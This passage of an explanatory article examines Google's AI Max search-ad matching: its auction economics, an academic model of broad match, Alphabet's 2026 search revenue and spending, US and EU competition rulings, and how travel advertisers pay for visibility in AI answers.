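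Google's real auction can fill several ad positions at once, and its Ad Rank depends on quality and other factors as well as bid. In a textbook auction that accounts for quality, if a competitor's ad were half as good as the pool shop's, its $1.20 bid would count as $0.60, and the shop would pay about $0.60.

Automated bidding also limits the gain. If the pool shop has a target ROAS, the software may bid less when clicks get more expensive, and the shop may drop out of some auctions.

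Google can earn more while its average cost per click falls. If it sells 100 clicks at $1.20 and AI Max adds 20 at $0.30, revenue rises from $120 to $126, but the average cost per click drops to $1.05. The average therefore can't show whether AI Max has made individual auctions more expensive.

### When advertisers gain from wider matching

*Keyword Management Costs and “Broad Match” in Sponsored Search Advertising* (Amaldoss, Jerath and Sayedi, 2016) mathematically models broad match with automated bidding, which resembles part of what AI Max does. In the basic model, two advertisers compete for one ad position. With exact match, each advertiser knows what a click is worth to it but must pay to manage the keyword, which includes setting bids, adapting ads and measuring results. With broad match, the search engine does this work for free but may misjudge the click's value and bid too much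 or too little.

If the search engine's bids are accurate and managing keywords is expensive enough, both advertisers gain from broad match. If the bids are very inaccurate, both stay with exact match. Between these extremes, the advertisers face what Amaldoss and colleagues call a prisoner's dilemma, in which each sensibly chooses broad match but both end up worse off than if it didn't exist.

Advertisers can lose in two ways. Cheaper participation brings their rivals into more auctions, and it allows the search engine to raise its minimum price. With exact match, the search engine has to keep that price lower to attract advertisers who also have keywords to manage. The most profitable minimum price is:

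R = (3 − √(1 + 8c)) ÷ 4

Here c is the cost of managing the keyword. Suppose c is 5 cents and a click's value to each advertiser is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1. The best minimum price is then about 45 cents. Broad match removes the cost, which raises the best minimum price to 50 cents.

The table applies the model's assumptions to this example. The amounts are averages per auction, including auctions in which nobody buys the ad position.

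| Both advertisers use | Profit for each advertiser | Search engine's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 7.2 cents | 36.9 cents |
| Broad match with accurate bids | 8.3 cents | 41.7 cents |
| Broad match with bids up to 30 cents too high or low | 6.9 cents | 41.8 cents |

In the last row, if one advertiser went back to exact match while the other did not, it would earn only about 6.0 cents, so neither has a reason to switch back. The search engine earns more in both broad match cases than it did with exact match.

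The search engine also earns slightly more when its bids are less accurate. A bid that is too high can raise the price, but lowering a bid that is already below the minimum doesn't reduce its revenue. Amaldoss and colleagues conclude that a search engine should make broad match just accurate enough for advertisers to use it. In this example, though, inaccuracy adds only about a fifth of a cent. The model also doesn't account for people clicking less often when ads are irrelevant, which would give Google a much stronger reason to match ads well.

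Even perfectly accurate broad match reduces advertisers' profits when enough of them compete. When one advertiser manages keywords at lower cost than another, broad match removes that advantage, which hurts the first and helps the second. A large retailer with a skilled search team may therefore have more to lose from its rivals' use of AI Max than a small shop that never had time for keywords.

In a summary from Columbia Business School, Kinshuk Jerath said that search engines are "actually the only real winners" from tools like broad match. His claim goes further than the model, in which advertisers also benefit when bids are accurate and keyword management is costly. AI Max could also help advertisers in ways the model leaves out, such as better ad text and landing pages.

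The prisoner's dilemma also affects how an advertiser should interpret its own test. The test compares results with AI Max on and off while competitors behave the same way toward both groups. It may correctly show that the pool shop earns more with AI Max on, even if the shop earned even more before its competitors started using it. The shop should follow the result, since it can't control its competitors, but the result doesn't prove that AI Max has made pool shops as a group better off.

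### Search revenue and capital spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reports AI Max's revenue as part of "Google Search and other". This category brought in $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 percent more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reported 17 percent growth for the second quarter in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026).

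| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search and other revenue | $63.3 billion | $63.4 billion |
| Growth from a year earlier | 17% | 12% |
| Capital spending | $44.9 billion | $51.4 billion |
| Cash from operations | $39.1 billion | $42.3 billion |

The spending and cash figures come from Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026), a Japanese investor's review of Alphabet's results.

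More clicks accounted for about two-thirds of the third-quarter growth. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that paid clicks rose 8 percent and the average cost per click rose 4 percent, according to Alphabet's quarterly filing. Together these give growth of about 12 percent (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12). Wider matching could have contributed to both increases, but so could many other things. The click figure also includes clicks on ads in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play.

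Pichai said the number of searches was growing at its fastest rate in five years, which could have increased clicks without AI Max. Yet paid clicks grew more slowly in the third quarter than their 11 percent average for the first nine months, so the extra searches didn't bring a matching acceleration in ad clicks. Google has an interest in a product that can place ads on more of those searches.

On earnings calls, executives have talked about AI Max's reach instead of its revenue. In July 2026, they reported more than 500,000 advertisers and said AI Max was unlocking billions of new searches on which Google could sell ads, according to Search Engine Land. The value of those searches depends on how many people click. If three in every 100 searches led to a $1 click, a billion searches would bring in $30 million. Five billion would bring in $150 million, about 0.2 percent of one quarter's search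 revenue.

An estimate based on the number of advertisers can be much larger. If 500,000 advertisers each spent an extra $5,000 a quarter, Google would gain $2.5 billion, or about 4 percent of its quarterly search revenue. Both calculations rest on invented assumptions. An advertiser might also pay for AI Max clicks by cutting another Google campaign, in which case Google would gain less than the amount of AI Max's sales.

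Google says even less about the value of retail and travel ads. On the call for the third quarter of 2025, an executive said that retail and financial services contributed most to that quarter's 15 percent growth in search revenue, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript*. The executive gave no dollar amount for retail in those remarks. The quarter ended seven months before Google announced the Shopping and travel expansion, so the remarks show why retail matters to Google but not what the expansion has added.

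Alphabet's capital spending in the second and third quarters of 2026 totaled $96.3 billion, about three-quarters of its search revenue in those months. In the third quarter it spent $9.1 billion more on capital projects than it took in from operations. Rijo reported that it also had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments.

Only part of this investment can be counted as the cost of improving search ads. Alphabet's cloud business, which sells computing power and AI services to other companies, doubled its revenue to $30.7 billion in the third quarter and accounted for about 60 percent of Alphabet's revenue growth. Search revenue grew by nearly $7 billion from a year earlier. Alphabet can use the same kinds of data centers for cloud customers, its Gemini models and advertising. It doesn't publish AI Max's revenue or share of the cost, so nobody outside the company can calculate the return on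 the investment.

### What the US search case decided

Wider matching also raises a competition question, because advertisers who dislike it need an alternative to Google. In August 2024, in *United States v. Google*, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. He found that Google could raise the price of those ads without worrying about rivals.

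The ruling covered keyword matching and search data as well as prices. Google had gradually loosened its match types, so that even exact match covered searches with different wording. Advertisers couldn't opt out of the looser matching. Google had also given advertisers less information about the searches that triggered their ads. Mehta treated both changes as evidence that Google could make its text ads worse for advertisers without losing their business.

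However, Mehta's remedies ruling of September 2025 didn't require Google to bring back strict exact match or give advertisers more detailed data on individual searches. Google must publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Mehta also banned exclusive distribution contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors, but he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser.

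Advertisers therefore gained some information about changes to the auction, but no new control over which searches their keywords match. Data sharing could help them eventually if it leads to a stronger rival search engine where they can advertise. Alphabet's executives didn't mention the remedies ruling on their next earnings call, according to AdExchanger's *Google shakes off its troubles and outperforms on revenue yet again*.

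Mehta's rulings came before the Shopping and travel expansion and didn't decide whether AI Max is lawful. Advertisers can also turn off AI Max's search term matching in ordinary Search campaigns, unlike the changes to exact match. Still, his findings explain why Google may be able to add features that advertisers dislike. A retailer that objects can move some spending to Bing but will reach far fewer people there.

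### Europe's case over shopping and travel results

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union law that bars the largest technology platforms from favoring their own services. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, fined Google €460 million for doing so in its search results. The rest of that day's €890 million in fines concerned Google's app store (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The full decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), lists shopping, flight, train and lodging services among those Google favored.

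Bethell wrote in *An update on our compliance with the DMA* that Google had already made more than 20 changes to European search results. The Commission decided that they weren't enough and gave Google 60 days to comply. The fine is small for Google, which makes more than that from search ads in a day. But the Commission can add penalties of up to 5 percent of worldwide turnover if Google doesn't comply, so the order to change its results matters more than the fine.

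In Europe, only comparison-shopping services can bid for places in Google's block of product ads. Retailers have to advertise through one of these services, such as Google Shopping, which competes with outside companies in the same auctions. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, Google shows the block only if it expects the product ads to outperform the text ads it could show instead.

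The Commission concluded that the block itself works as a comparison-shopping service and that Google treats it better than it treats outside services. If Google has to make the block less prominent, European retailers may get fewer clicks from product ads. AI Max's option to show a text ad instead could then become more useful to them, though Google might also have to change how it chooses between text and product ads. In July the Commission was still assessing the changes Google had proposed for shopping ads.

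Google already changed the layout of its travel results in Europe on 8 September. The new layout shows one specialized search engine at the top, such as a hotel comparison site, and two more below it in less detail. A row of individual hotels, airlines or restaurants follows, without features such as real-time prices, Reuters reported.

Google said the new layout made its results worse and helped intermediaries at the expense of local businesses. The Next Web's *Google made search worse in Europe, and said so out loud* (2026) found this plausible but noted that outsiders couldn't check Google's evidence. For example, Google said that earlier DMA changes had cut free direct booking traffic to European businesses by 30 percent, but it hadn't published the data or the period it compared. European hotels could check that figure against their own booking records.

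Google appealed the fines in October, according to Rijo. An appeal doesn't postpone the payment deadline, although Google can provide a financial guarantee instead of paying immediately. The decision doesn't cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, but the Commission is discussing with Google how to apply the same principles to those features. The talks could eventually affect the AI answers in which AI Max ads appear.

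### Buying back free traffic

Skift argues that Google built the AI features that are taking free traffic from travel companies, and is now selling those companies ads in the same features. AltexSoft's *Google Expands AI Max to Travel as Classic Search Clicks Face Pressure* is more cautious. It says travel brands may get fewer clicks from ordinary results if Google answers more questions itself, and describes AI Max as "a paid way to stay visible".

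The expansion could benefit Google without bringing the Lisbon hotel any extra guests. Suppose the hotel normally gets 20 bookings a month from free search results. AI answers reduce that to 15, and ads bring in another five at a cost to the hotel of €30 per booking. The hotel is back to 20 bookings, but it now pays Google €150 a month.

A fair experiment would show that the ads brought in five extra bookings, because the hotel would have had only 15 without them. The hotel would be right to keep buying the ads if each booking earned more than €30. But the experiment wouldn't show that the hotel used to get those five bookings for free. To see that, the hotel would need to track its free and paid bookings together over a longer period, allowing for changes in season, prices and the number of visitors to Lisbon.

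Google answers with its usual argument for AI Max, that search habits have changed and advertisers need tools that can keep up. The argument is partly right. A traveler who asks for a walkable area of Lisbon with good food might never have found a particular hotel in a list of links for "hotels in Lisbon", so an ad shown in response to that question could bring the hotel a guest it would otherwise have missed.

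But changing habits don't fully answer Skift's objection, because Google's design choices also help determine whether a traveler sees a free link, an AI answer or an ad. Free hotel links were hard to find even without AI answers. Outside Europe, people searching for hotels have to scroll past sponsored links, booking recommendations and price-comparison tools to reach the ordinary results, according to *Google complies with EU rules for travel searches*.

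A travel company can appear in AI answers by using ordinary keywords, so Skift's argument is weaker where it implies that AI Max is required. A hotel does need AI Max to use its price feed in the new travel campaigns. The hotel pays for the click either way, so Google can profit from the move to AI answers even when an advertiser turns down AI Max.
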